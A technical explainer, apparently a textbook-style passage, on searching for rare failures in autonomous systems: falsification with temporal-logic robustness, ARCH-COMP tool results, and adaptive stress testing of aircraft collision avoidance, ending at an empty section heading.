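# Searching for rare failures in autonomous systems: falsification, adaptive stress testing and what an unsuccessful search shows

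## Why random simulation misses rare failures

Engineers who build aircraft collision avoidance systems or automated vehicles do much of their testing in simulation, where they run the system through encounters with other traffic and look for failures. A mature system fails so rarely that a tester who draws encounters at random, as they might arise in service, can simulate for weeks without seeing a failure. Researchers have therefore developed methods that look for failures deliberately. Falsification searches for any run that violates a stated safety requirement, often using numerical optimization. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the failure most likely to happen in operation, usually with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur in operation, then corrects for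 this to estimate how often the system fails.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) groups these methods into one field, safety validation, which investigates whether a system meets a safety requirement in the conditions where it will operate. The methods share a vocabulary, and they exist because random simulation takes so much computation to find rare failures.

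### The parts of a simulation test

The system under test is the controller, planner or collision avoidance logic whose failures the tester is looking for. The environment is everything else in the simulator, including other aircraft or cars, the weather, and often the pilot or driver. Tests have to include the environment because, as Corso and colleagues point out, a rule against hitting pedestrians concerns the pedestrians as well as the car.

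Disturbances are whatever the tester may vary during a run, such as sensor noise, wind, or the actions of pilots, drivers and pedestrians. A run has many time steps, and the tester chooses a disturbance for each, which gives a sequence x = (x₁, x₂, …). If the system and the rules of the environment are fixed, x determines the whole history of the simulation, written f(x). Even with only ten options at each of 50 steps, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible sequences.

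The tester decides what counts as a disturbance, and that decision limits what the test can find. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the older TCAS. Their simulator modelled the sensors, the pilots and the motion of the aircraft, but the only thing that varied randomly was how the pilots flew when they were not carrying out an instruction from the system. The radar had no noise, and every pilot complied with a first instruction after exactly five seconds. No search in that simulator could find a failure that requires a noisy radar or a pilot who never complies.

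The disturbance model is a probability distribution p that describes how likely each sequence of disturbances is in operation. Experts can specify it, or analysts can fit it to data. For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues used a statistical model of pilot behavior fitted to radar records from the whole US airspace.

The last part is the safety property, written ψ, which rules out a specified bad event. In aviation this is usually a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A run that violates the property is a failure, and the sequence of disturbances that produced it is a counterexample. Such properties suit simulation because a single finite run can refute them. A requirement that something good eventually happen, with no deadline, is harder to refute by example, because it might still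 happen after the run ends.

### Black-box testing and formal verification

Most of the methods treat the system under test as a black box, which means the tester only supplies inputs and observes outputs. Sometimes the tester has no choice, as when the FAA gave Lee and colleagues ACAS X as a compiled program that they could start and step forward but whose internal state was hidden. In other cases, such as a neural network with many millions of parameters, the tester can read the whole system but learns little from reading it.

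Formal verification works from the inside. It represents the system as a mathematical model and tries to prove that the safety property holds under every possible disturbance. Success yields something that black-box sampling generally cannot, a proof that the model contains no failures, and several of the techniques produce a counterexample when the property is false. (An automated theorem prover may also simply fail to find a proof, which leaves the question open.)

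Formal verification struggles with systems that have large and complicated state spaces because it has to account for every possible execution. Lee and colleagues note that applications often simplify the model or check only part of the system, and a proof then covers only what the engineers modeled. Verification works on small neural networks, but Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) still described large networks as a challenge in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. Black-box testing can run the actual software but doesn't provide a proof. The two approaches are complementary, and *Algorithms for Validation*, a university textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both.

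### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide black-box validation into three tasks. Write f(x) ∉ ψ for "the run that x produces violates the safety property". Falsification asks for any counterexample, whatever its probability:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

Most-likely failure analysis, the task that AST addresses, asks for the counterexample with the highest likelihood under the disturbance model:

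maximize p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ.

Failure probability estimation asks how often a run drawn from the disturbance model fails:

P = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], with x drawn from p.

Here 1{…} equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its average over the disturbance model is the failure probability. The capital P distinguishes this probability from the disturbance model p(x).

Falsification is the least demanding task and is often enough for a developer who wants to find bugs, but the counterexamples it finds may be of no practical interest. Lee and colleagues describe an oncoming car that swerves into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, and a tester who can steer the other car freely can nearly always produce such a collision. Ranking failures by likelihood moves these cases down the list.

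Finding one failure, however likely, does not show how much else can go wrong. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticizes falsification methods in general for tending to settle on one failure and leaving the rest of the space unexplored. The failure probability covers every way of failing and is the quantity that matters for certification. Moss and colleagues argue that estimating it can also accomplish the other two tasks, finding a failure and finding the most likely one, because the estimation generates a distribution of failures from which the tester can pick the likeliest. This works only to the extent that the estimation method has reached all the important failures.

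When disturbances are continuous, p(x) is a probability density, so any exact sequence of wind speeds has probability zero. We can use the density only to compare sequences. The failure with the highest density can therefore belong to a group of failures that hardly ever occurs.

### What direct Monte Carlo costs

The simplest way to estimate P is direct Monte Carlo, which draws N sequences from the disturbance model, simulates each one, and divides the number of failures by N. The estimate is unbiased, and the method requires only the ability to run the system. Each run fails independently with probability P, so P determines how many runs an accurate estimate needs.

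Take first the wait for a single failure. Let m be the average number of runs up to and including the first one. The tester always spends one run, and with probability 1 − P that run succeeds and the wait begins again, so m = 1 + (1 − P)m, which gives m = 1/P. A system that fails once in a million runs takes a million runs on average to show its first failure. The spread around this average is wide. The chance that N runs contain no failure is (1 − P)^N, or roughly e^(−NP) when P is small, so a tester who budgets exactly 1/P runs still has a 37% chance of seeing nothing. (What a tester may conclude about P from a series of runs without failure is a separate matter, for a later section.)

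Measuring P takes far longer than seeing one failure. The outcome of one run, counted as 0 or 1, has variance P(1 − P). The average of N independent outcomes has variance P(1 − P)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by P gives the relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a fraction of the quantity itself:

relative standard error = √((1 − P)/(NP)).

For small P, a relative error of ε therefore requires about N = 1/(Pε²) runs. With P at one in a million and ε at 10%, that is 100 million runs, which would take a single processor a little over three years at one second per run. Beh, Morio and Simatos (2025), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, do the same calculation for one in ten million and get a billion runs. NP is the expected number of failures in the sample, so 10% precision requires collecting about 100 failures,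 and the tester must also simulate all the uneventful runs in between. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a research talk, calls this growth in the number of runs as failures become rarer the "curse of rarity".

An estimate with a standard error of 10% can still miss the true failure probability P by more than 10%. *Safe Start* (2026) uses Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation from the variance alone, to derive a sample size that limits this risk. A sample of (1 − P)/(Pε²α) runs is enough to keep the probability of a relative error greater than ε to at most α. For P of one in a million, ε = 10% and α = 5%, that is two billion runs. Chebyshev's inequality is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives about 380 million, still nearly four times the 100 million needed for a 10% standard error.

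With too few runs, the estimated failure probability tends to be either zero or much too high. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives an example from structural engineering, where the true probability is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. In 30 repetitions of direct Monte Carlo with 4,000 samples each, 29 produced no failures and gave an estimate of zero. The other must have produced a single failure, giving an estimate of 1/4,000, about 17 times the true value. With 8,000 samples each, 27 of the 30 repetitions still gave an estimate of zero.

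Direct Monte Carlo can still be useful when failures are not too rare and the simulator is fast. Lee and colleagues reproduce results from a set of 5,956,128 simulated encounters in which the probability of an NMAC was about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter with ACAS X and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ with TCAS. If every encounter is weighted equally, the ACAS X figure rests on roughly 1,000 NMACs and has a relative standard error near 3%, which is precise enough to distinguish the two systems. With errors of 10% on each figure, and independent samples, the gap would be under two standard errors and could easily be due to chance. This precision required millions of encounters, even though the failure probability was not especially small. With slower simulators, the computing budget allows far fewer runs. On a commercial trucking system, for example, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA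 for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, found collisions by directed search where traditional Monte Carlo found none.

### An example with two failure regions

A toy problem makes it possible to compare the methods with a known answer. Each run takes one disturbance x, drawn from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). One can think of a gust of wind, in units of its usual variation. The system fails in two regions:

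| Failure region | Probability | Average wait for a first failure there |
|---|---|---|
| x between 3 and 3.01 | about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | about 22,900 runs |
| x below −3.2 | about 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,460 runs |
| Either | about 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,370 runs |

A black-box tester sees only whether each run failed, whereas someone who can read the failure condition needs no simulation. Formal verification has the same advantage on a larger scale.

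The three tasks have different answers here. For falsification, any failing value will do, including x = −7, although a gust at least that far below the mean comes up only about once in 800 billion draws. The most likely failure is x = 3, at the edge of the narrow strip, where the density is 1.86 times as high as at −3.2. But the strip is so thin that it contributes only 6% of the failure probability. The other 94% comes from the region below −3.2, and a tester who stopped at the most likely failure would not know about that region.

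Direct Monte Carlo has the opposite problem. It needs about 137,000 runs to estimate the failure probability with a 10% standard error. If the tester can run only 10,000, those runs will contain about seven failures from the lower region on average, and the chance that they contain none from there is about one in a thousand. The chance that all 10,000 miss the narrow strip is about 65%. If they do, the tester has a rough but usable estimate of P and several counterexamples to study, but has not seen the region that contains the most likely failure.

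## Falsification: measuring distance to failure and minimizing it

Direct Monte Carlo uses only whether each run failed, although the simulator records the whole encounter. A run in which two aircraft pass 600 feet apart is nearer to failure than one in which they pass five miles apart. Most falsification methods measure this distance to failure with a number called the robustness of the run, and search for disturbances that push it below zero, which means the run failed. The tester can extend this measure from collisions to any requirement by writing the requirement in a formal language from which a program can calculate robustness.

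### Stating the requirement

Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a distance or an engine speed. Its smallest formulas are comparisons, which one can put in the form g(s) ≥ 0, where s stands for the signals the simulator records. Larger formulas join these with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with three operators about time:

- always, □φ: the formula φ holds at every moment from now on;
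- eventually, ◇φ: φ holds at some moment from now on;
- until, φ₁ U φ₂: φ₂ becomes true at some moment, and φ₁ holds up to then.

A subscript restricts an operator to a window of time. Corso and colleagues give the example ◇[0,100](d < 10), which requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. Operators can also nest, so □(a → ◇[0,2] b) means that whenever a happens, b must follow within two seconds. The rule against near mid-air collisions needs only one temporal operator. With d_h for the horizontal distance between the aircraft and d_v for the vertical distance, both in feet, it is

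□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100).

Some of the work described below uses metric temporal logic (MTL). It is closely related to signal temporal logic, but its smallest formulas refer to regions of the state space instead of stating inequalities.

### From a verdict to a distance

A formula by itself still gives only a yes or no. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, start from two signals that both satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units". One satisfies it comfortably, but adding a little noise to the other makes it break the rule. They define the robustness of a signal as its distance to the nearest signal with the opposite result, where distance is the largest gap between the two signals at any moment.

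Computing this distance directly would mean comparing the signal with every signal that has the opposite verdict. Fainekos and Pappas instead calculate a number from the structure of the formula and prove that it never overstates the distance. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give the calculation for STL. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t. Then:

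- ρ(g(s) ≥ 0, t) = g(s(t))
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂, t) = min(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t))
- ρ(φ₁ ∨ φ₂, t) = max(ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t))
- ρ(φ₁ U_I φ₂, t) = the maximum, over moments t′ in the window I after t, of min(ρ(φ₂, t′), the lowest value of ρ(φ₁) between t and t′)

An "and" takes the minimum because it fails as soon as its weaker part fails. For each moment t′ at which φ₂ might come true, the last line takes the worst margin that the requirement has up to then, and the result is the largest of these margins. The other two temporal operators follow from it. "Eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and since "true" has infinite robustness, this reduces to the maximum of ρ(φ) over the window. "Always φ" means "not eventually not φ", and the two minus signs turn the maximum into a minimum.

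The calculated number can be far smaller than the real distance. For example, every signal satisfies the formula "s ≥ 0 or s < 0", so no signal violates it and the real distance is infinite. But the rules above give the absolute value of s, which is zero when s is zero.

### What the sign guarantees

A run with positive robustness satisfies the formula, and one with negative robustness violates it. At exactly zero, either verdict is possible. If a run has robustness ρ = r, any other run in which every compared quantity g stays within |r| of its value in the first run, at every moment, has the same verdict.

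That guarantee covers changes in the recorded signals but not changes in the disturbances. A slightly stronger gust can push an aircraft across a threshold in the collision avoidance logic, so that the pilot gets a different instruction and flies a very different path. A large margin in one run therefore doesn't prove that a run with slightly different disturbances would also avoid failure.

The guarantee also assumes that the signal is known at every moment, but a simulator reports it only at intervals. Two aircraft closing at 500 knots cover about 840 feet in a second, so a simulator that reports their positions once a second can miss an NMAC. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which the guarantee holds for sampled values. Roughly, the signal must not be able to move further between samples than the robustness calculated from the samples. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011),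 in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that numerical error in the simulation also leaves a band around zero in which the calculated robustness does not establish whether the requirement is met.

Robustness measures margins in the quantities a requirement compares, such as distance or speed, but not margins in time. Donzé and Maler illustrate this with three signals that each have to become positive before a deadline. The first is positive for most of the allowed window, the second has a single short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. All three reach the same peak and so have the same robustness, though a slight delay would make the third fail. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time without changing whether the signal meets the requirement.

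### Near mid-air collisions, in different units

To apply the rules to the NMAC property, note that "not both close" means that at least one of the two distances is large enough. The "or" gives a maximum and the "always" a minimum:

ρ = minimum over time of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100).

In this example, the simulator records a run at three moments. The table gives the two margins at each moment, first in feet and then divided by their thresholds of 500 and 100 feet.

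| Horizontal and vertical distance (feet) | Margins in feet | Larger margin | Margins divided by thresholds | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 and 50 | 2,500 and −50 | 2,500 | 5.0 and −0.5 | 5.0 |
| 700 and 150 | 200 and 50 | 200 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 450 and 130 | −50 and 30 | 30 | −0.1 and 0.3 | 0.3 |

The robustness is 30 feet, or 0.3 after the division. Both values come from the last moment, when the aircraft were too close horizontally and only the vertical distance prevented an NMAC.

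The two versions differ at the middle moment. If another disturbance had brought the aircraft to 110 feet apart vertically instead of 150, the larger margin in feet would still be 200, because the horizontal margin is the larger one. After the division, the larger margin would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, so a search could detect that the encounter had become more dangerous at that moment.

Mixed units cause a bigger problem. If the simulator reports horizontal distance in nautical miles and vertical distance in feet, as is common in aviation, the larger margins at the three moments become about 0.41, 50 and 30. The minimum is now 0.41, from the first moment, when the aircraft were 3,000 feet apart. The sign is still correct, but a search that minimizes this number will focus on the wrong part of the encounter.

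Dividing by the thresholds easily fixes this property, except when a threshold is zero, as in a requirement that altitude stay above ground level. Corso and colleagues mention scaling each variable by its range instead, but the tester may not know the range in advance.

An automatic transmission used in the annual ARCH-COMP competition for verification tools has a similar problem. One of its requirements, in the version given by Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. "If A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so the robustness is the larger of two terms:

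max(highest engine speed − 3,000, 35 − highest car speed in the first four seconds).

A run in which the engine peaks at 3,500 rpm has a robustness of 500 whether the car's top speed is 10 or 34. Speed affects the robustness only when the engine's peak is at most 35 rpm above the limit.

### Searching for the minimum

Falsification now becomes a numerical optimization problem. The tester chooses a sequence of disturbances x, runs the simulator, calculates the robustness ρ(x) of the result, and uses it to choose the next x. The search stops when ρ(x) is negative, because that x is a counterexample.

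The toy problem from the previous section, in which the system fails when x is between 3 and 3.01 or below −3.2, shows how much the extra information can help. Its robustness is

ρ(x) = min(max(3 − x, x − 3.01), x + 3.2).

The value is 3 at x = 0, 2 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 2. Because the values fall steadily toward the narrow strip, a search that shortens its steps near the strip can land inside it after about ten runs, whereas ten thousand random draws miss it 65% of the time. But the search then stops without any evidence of the region below x = −3.2, which contains 94% of the failure probability. A search that started anywhere to the left of x = −0.1 and moved only downhill in small steps would have found that region and missed the strip.

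Real problems have many more dimensions. A throttle position can in principle change at every instant, so the tester has to describe the input signal with a finite list of numbers. In one ARCH-COMP model, a line of five cars follows a lead driver whose throttle and brake stay constant within each of 20 segments, so there are 40 numbers to search over. This search cannot find a failure that requires the driver to press and release the brake twice within five seconds.

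### Simulated annealing with hit-and-run moves

Abbas and colleagues search with a random walk that tends toward lower robustness but sometimes accepts higher values. This is a form of simulated annealing, which is named after the slow cooling of metals. They implemented it in S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox.

1. Pick a starting input x, simulate it, and calculate ρ(x).
2. Pick a random direction v, a vector of length one.
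3. Work out how far one can travel from x, forwards and backwards along v, before leaving the permitted range of inputs.
4. Draw a step δ within those limits, from a distribution centered near zero, and propose x′ = x + δv.
5. Simulate x′ and calculate ρ(x′). If it is negative, stop and return x′.
6. If ρ(x′) is no higher than ρ(x), move to x′. If it is higher, move there with probability e^(−β(ρ(x′) − ρ(x))), and otherwise stay at x.
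7. Return to step 2, until the budget of simulations runs out.

Steps 2 to 4 are the "hit-and-run" moves. Suppose x has two components, a throttle of 50 on a scale of 0 to 100 and a brake of 100 on a scale of 0 to 325, and the random direction is (0.6, −0.8). In the forward direction, the throttle reaches its limit after a distance of 83.3, before the brake reaches zero at 125. In the backward direction, the throttle again reaches its limit first, at 83.3. The search therefore draws δ between −83.3 and 83.3, and a draw of 20 gives a proposal with the throttle at 62 and the brake at 84. Because the search works out the limits first, every proposal is a legal input. An ordinary random step in all directions would often land outside the range.

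The number β controls how readily the walk goes uphill. If the current robustness is 30 and the proposal has 40, then β = 0.1 gives a 37% chance of moving and β = 1 gives less than one in 20,000. A walk that never goes uphill gets stuck in the first hollow it enters, while one that always accepts wanders without using the robustness at all. Classical simulated annealing raises β on a schedule, so that the search roams early and settles later. Abbas and colleagues adjust it as they go: they raise β when the walk accepts too many proposals and lower it when the walk accepts too few, aiming for about one acceptance per rejection. They can also adjust the typical length of a step. (Because β multiplies a difference in robustness, a sensible value for feet is the wrong value for nautical miles.)

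In the long run, for fixed β, the walk visits each input in proportion to e^(−βρ(x)), so inputs with low robustness come up exponentially more often. This theorem describes only the limit, and Abbas and colleagues describe the number of steps needed to approach it as invariably large. A tester who can run only a thousand or so simulations can't rely on it. If the search finds no failure, it still returns the run with the lowest robustness it encountered, which a designer may want to see because it shows where the safety margin is thin.

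The method requires only that the simulator accept an input, run to the end, report the signals, and give the same output each time for the same input. If the simulator draws its own random numbers, the tester must fix them or include them in x.

### Other ways to search

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of inputs from a multivariate normal distribution, simulates each one, and ranks them by robustness. It then moves the center of the distribution toward the best inputs and stretches the distribution along the directions in which they lie, so the next batch explores further that way. It requires no more of the simulator than simulated annealing does, and the simulations in a batch can run in parallel. CMA-ES uses only the ranking, so multiplying every robustness value by ten changes nothing. If all the inputs in a batch have the same robustness, however,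 the ranking is arbitrary and the search drifts.

When each simulation is slow, Bayesian optimization may be a better choice. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the robustness values seen so far. The model predicts the robustness of any untried input and gives an uncertainty, and the search next simulates an input for which the prediction is low or the uncertainty high. This gets a lot of information from each simulation, but it depends on nearby inputs having similar robustness, and a controller that switches between modes can make the robustness jump. ARIsTEO, one of the ARCH-COMP tools, uses a related idea for models that take hours to simulate. It fits a faster approximation of the system, searches that for failures, and checks each candidate on the original model. If the original model doesn't fail on a candidate, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation.

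Rapidly exploring random trees, a method from robot path planning, build a run piece by piece instead of choosing the whole of x in advance. The algorithm keeps a tree of the states it has reached. In each round it picks a random target state, finds the nearest state in the tree, tries one or more disturbances from there for a short time, and adds the resulting state closest to the target. This spreads the tree through the space of reachable situations even where the robustness is flat. The simulator must expose the state of the environment and be able to resume from any earlier state. The compiled ACAS X program in the previous section did not expose its internal state, so a tester would have to replay the disturbances from the start to return to a branch. Finding the nearest state also raises the problem of units again, since someone has to decide how many feet of altitude count as much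 as one knot of speed.

### How the tools compare

S-TaLiRo and Donzé's toolbox Breach both calculate robustness and search for low values, and many later tools build on them. ARCH-COMP compares some of these later tools each year. Khandait and colleagues report on eight tools in the 2026 falsification category. The models include the transmission, a fuel controller, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, the line of five cars, a system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and, in most cases, up to 1,500 simulations per trial. Participants ran the experiments on their own computers and submitted their counterexamples. An organizer then checked the counterexamples with separate software where that software supported the model.

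The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded on each of five of the requirements. The rules fixed the shape of the input signals. "Random" means drawing inputs uniformly from the permitted range, without using robustness.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
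| If engine speed stays low, car speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Gap between the last two cars keeps returning to at least 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The same gap keeps returning to at least 8 and staying there for 5 seconds | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 | no result | 1 |
| Pacemaker delivers between 8 and 15 pulses in 10 seconds | 6 | 7 | 10 | no result | 0 | 10 | 10 |

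For the speed limit in the first row, random sampling found no failures in 15,000 simulations. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, needed 31 simulations on average, and GLLMPro found a failure on its first simulation every time. GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs, and its prompts keep the original signal names. Holding down the throttle and leaving the brake alone is an obvious input to try given knowledge of what they do, so this result probably owes more to knowledge about cars than to search. It's less clear why ATheNA failed, because its developers studied each model and wrote a guide to supplement the robustness, and for this requirement the guide favored high throttle and low brake.

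The requirement in the second row has the scale problem discussed above, in which engine speed in rpm can swamp car speed. Random sampling found a violation in all ten trials. Four tools that use robustness to guide the search did worse, though two of them, ATheNA and GLLMPro, each failed in only one trial. ForeSee, which did well, addresses the scale problem by using a tree search to decide which part of the formula to work on and then applying CMA-ES to that part alone, so it doesn't have to compare the robustness of different parts. The comparison is a little unfair to Ψ-TaLiRo, because its Bayesian optimizer had to split 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a given model.

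Yet ForeSee never solved the third problem, which random sampling solved in about a dozen simulations on average. That requirement contains a single comparison, so ForeSee has no mismatch of units to correct. A team that chose ForeSee for its results on the first two rows and then tested only the gap between the last two cars would have reported no failures in a system that fails often. Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner.

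The form of the input signals can matter more than the choice of tool. Another transmission requirement says that the car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When the teams chose the form of the input signals, random sampling found a violation in one trial out of ten, and ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo never found one. With the fixed form, random sampling found a violation in every trial, after 21 simulations on average. Robustness is also hard to use as a guide for gear requirements, because a gear is either engaged or not and there is little in between to measure. For the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements, ATheNA's developers gave robustness a weight of zero and relied entirely on their own guides.

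With only ten trials per requirement, small differences between tools mean little. ForeSee solved the speed-limit problem in five of ten trials in the *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and in eight of ten in 2026, a change that chance alone could produce. The competition is also a weak test of how well tools find rare failures. Random sampling succeeded in all ten trials on 15 of the 29 requirements with fixed input signals, often within a few dozen simulations, whereas the aircraft systems in the previous section fail once in thousands of encounters or less often.

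The steam condenser is a harder case. In 2026, several tools with quite different search methods reported results for it, and none found a violation in any trial, with 1,500 simulations per trial. A violation does exist, because in 2025 a tool called FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, falsified the same requirement in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average.

### When the formula leaves out the harm

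All of these tools look for violations of the formula they are given. The pacemaker requirement shows what can go wrong when the formula is incomplete. It reads

□[0,10](count ≤ 15) ∧ ◇[0,10](count ≥ 8),

where "count" is the number of pulses the device has delivered so far. The permitted pacing rates run from 50 to 90. If those are pulses per minute, ten seconds should contain between 8 and 15 pulses, which is presumably where the two numbers come from.

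The pacemaker could deliver twelve pulses in the first five seconds of a ten-second run and none in the last five. A patient with no heartbeat of their own would have a racing pulse and then none for five seconds, long enough to faint. The run still satisfies the formula, because the count reaches 8 and never exceeds 15. The robustness of a run with n pulses in total is min(15 − n, n − 8), so this run scores 3, the highest value possible for a whole number of pulses. A steady ten pulses, one per second, would score only 2. A search for low robustness would therefore move away from the dangerous run, because it scores as safer than the healthy one. A formal proof of the requirement would not rule out the dangerous run either.

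Khandait and colleagues use the formula to compare tools, and nobody proposes it as a clinical standard. A better formula would also limit the time between beats. At the lowest rate of 50 per minute the gap is 1.2 seconds, so one could add □[0,8.8] ◇[0,1.2] beat, where "beat" is true at the moment of any heartbeat, paced or natural. A falsification tool reports runs that violate the formula or come close, and the run with the five-second pause does neither, so an engineer who had not thought of this requirement would be unlikely to learn it from the tool.

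## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the most likely failure

Falsification accepts any violation, even a collision that no controller could avoid, such as one with an oncoming car that swerves across at the last moment. Robustness alone gives no reason to prefer a failure that needs only ordinary driving over one that needs another driver to crash deliberately. AST includes the disturbance model in the search so that it favors more likely failures.

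Corso and colleagues give two ways to include the likelihood p(x) in the quantity that a falsification tool minimizes. One uses the robustness ρ(x) for safe runs and −p(x) for failures, which ranks every failure ahead of every safe run and likelier failures ahead of less likely ones. The other minimizes ρ(x) − λp(x) for all runs, with a weight λ that the tester chooses. Both work poorly for long runs, because p(x) is a product with one factor per time step and can easily be 10⁻¹⁸. Differences between such small numbers are negligible compared with a robustness measured in feet. AST instead uses the logarithm of the likelihood and builds the run one step at a time.

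### The objective and the reward

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) treats the search as a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated decisions in reinforcement learning. At each step, a learner picks an action, receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. The learner tries to maximize the total reward. In adaptive stress testing (AST), the learner is an adversary whose actions are the disturbances. The system under test is part of the adversary's environment and does not learn.

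Write p(xₜ | sₜ) for the likelihood of disturbance xₜ when the simulation is in state sₜ. The objective is to

maximize p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in a failure.

The product assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent once the state is known. A gust that lasts ten seconds must therefore be part of the state, or the model will treat it as ten independent gusts.

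Lee and colleagues turn this objective into a reward with three parts:

- a bonus R_E if the run ends in a failure;
- minus the miss distance, −d, if the run ends safely;
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for the disturbance at each step before the end.

The objective multiplies likelihoods, but reinforcement learning adds rewards, so the reward uses the logarithm of each likelihood. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the product. For example, three disturbances with likelihoods 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a product of 0.01. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.609 and −2.303, which add up to −4.605, the logarithm of 0.01. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the failure with the largest sum also has the largest product. This holds only among failures, which all receive the same bonus. Safe runs are also scored on miss distance, and using the product instead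 of the sum could change how they rank.

The learner uses the miss distance to judge which of two safe runs came closer to failing. For aircraft, Lee and colleagues use the straight-line distance at the closest point, which does not quite match the definition of an NMAC. Two aircraft 490 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically count as an NMAC, although the straight-line distance between them is about 498 feet. Two aircraft that pass one directly above the other with 110 feet between them are much closer but do not count. The bonus corrects the ranking once a failure is found, but until then the reward can steer the search toward encounters like the second, where the aircraft pass close together but too far apart vertically to be an NMAC.

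### How large the bonus must be

If the bonus is too small, a safe run can have the highest reward. This can happen in the toy problem from the first section, where the system fails when x is between 3 and 3.01 or below −3.2. The miss distance here is the distance from x to the nearest failing value.

| x | Result | Log-likelihood | Miss distance | Total reward, no bonus | Total reward, bonus of 10 |
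|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | −0.92 | 3 | −3.92 | −3.92 |
| 1 | safe | −1.42 | 2 | −3.42 | −3.42 |
| 3 | failure | −5.42 | | −5.42 | 4.58 |
| −3.3 | failure | −6.36 | | −6.36 | 3.64 |
| −7 | failure | −25.42 | | −25.42 | −15.42 |

Without a bonus, x = 1, a harmless gust, has the highest total. Any bonus above 2 ranks the most likely failure first. With a bonus of 10, the implausible gust at −7 ranks below the safe runs, which doesn't matter when more likely failures exist. But if −7 were the only failure, the best safe run would be x = −1, with a total of −7.42, and the bonus would have to exceed 18 to rank the failure first.

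Log-likelihoods vary much more when runs are long. One NMAC that Lee and colleagues report has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose logarithm is about −40. The tester doesn't know in advance how unlikely even the most likely failure will be, so it is safest to use a very large bonus for finding a failure or, equivalently, a very large penalty for ending without one.

The 2015 version gave a reward of 0 for a failure and −∞ for a safe end, so the total for a failing run was exactly its log-likelihood. But an infinite penalty gives all safe runs the same total, which leaves the search with nothing to guide it toward a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a more general form with a large finite penalty at a safe end and optional extra terms, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian. When no useful distance is available, the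 search must explore well without one. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) adapts Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the situations it has reached and returns to them before exploring further.

None of these rewards distinguishes a mild failure from a severe one. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), which tests the software that predicts an aircraft's path, includes severity in the reward. It also gives the whole reward at the end of the run and multiplies it by 100 when a failure occurs. The search then balances likelihood against severity, so the failure with the highest reward is not necessarily the most likely one.

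### Tree search over random seeds

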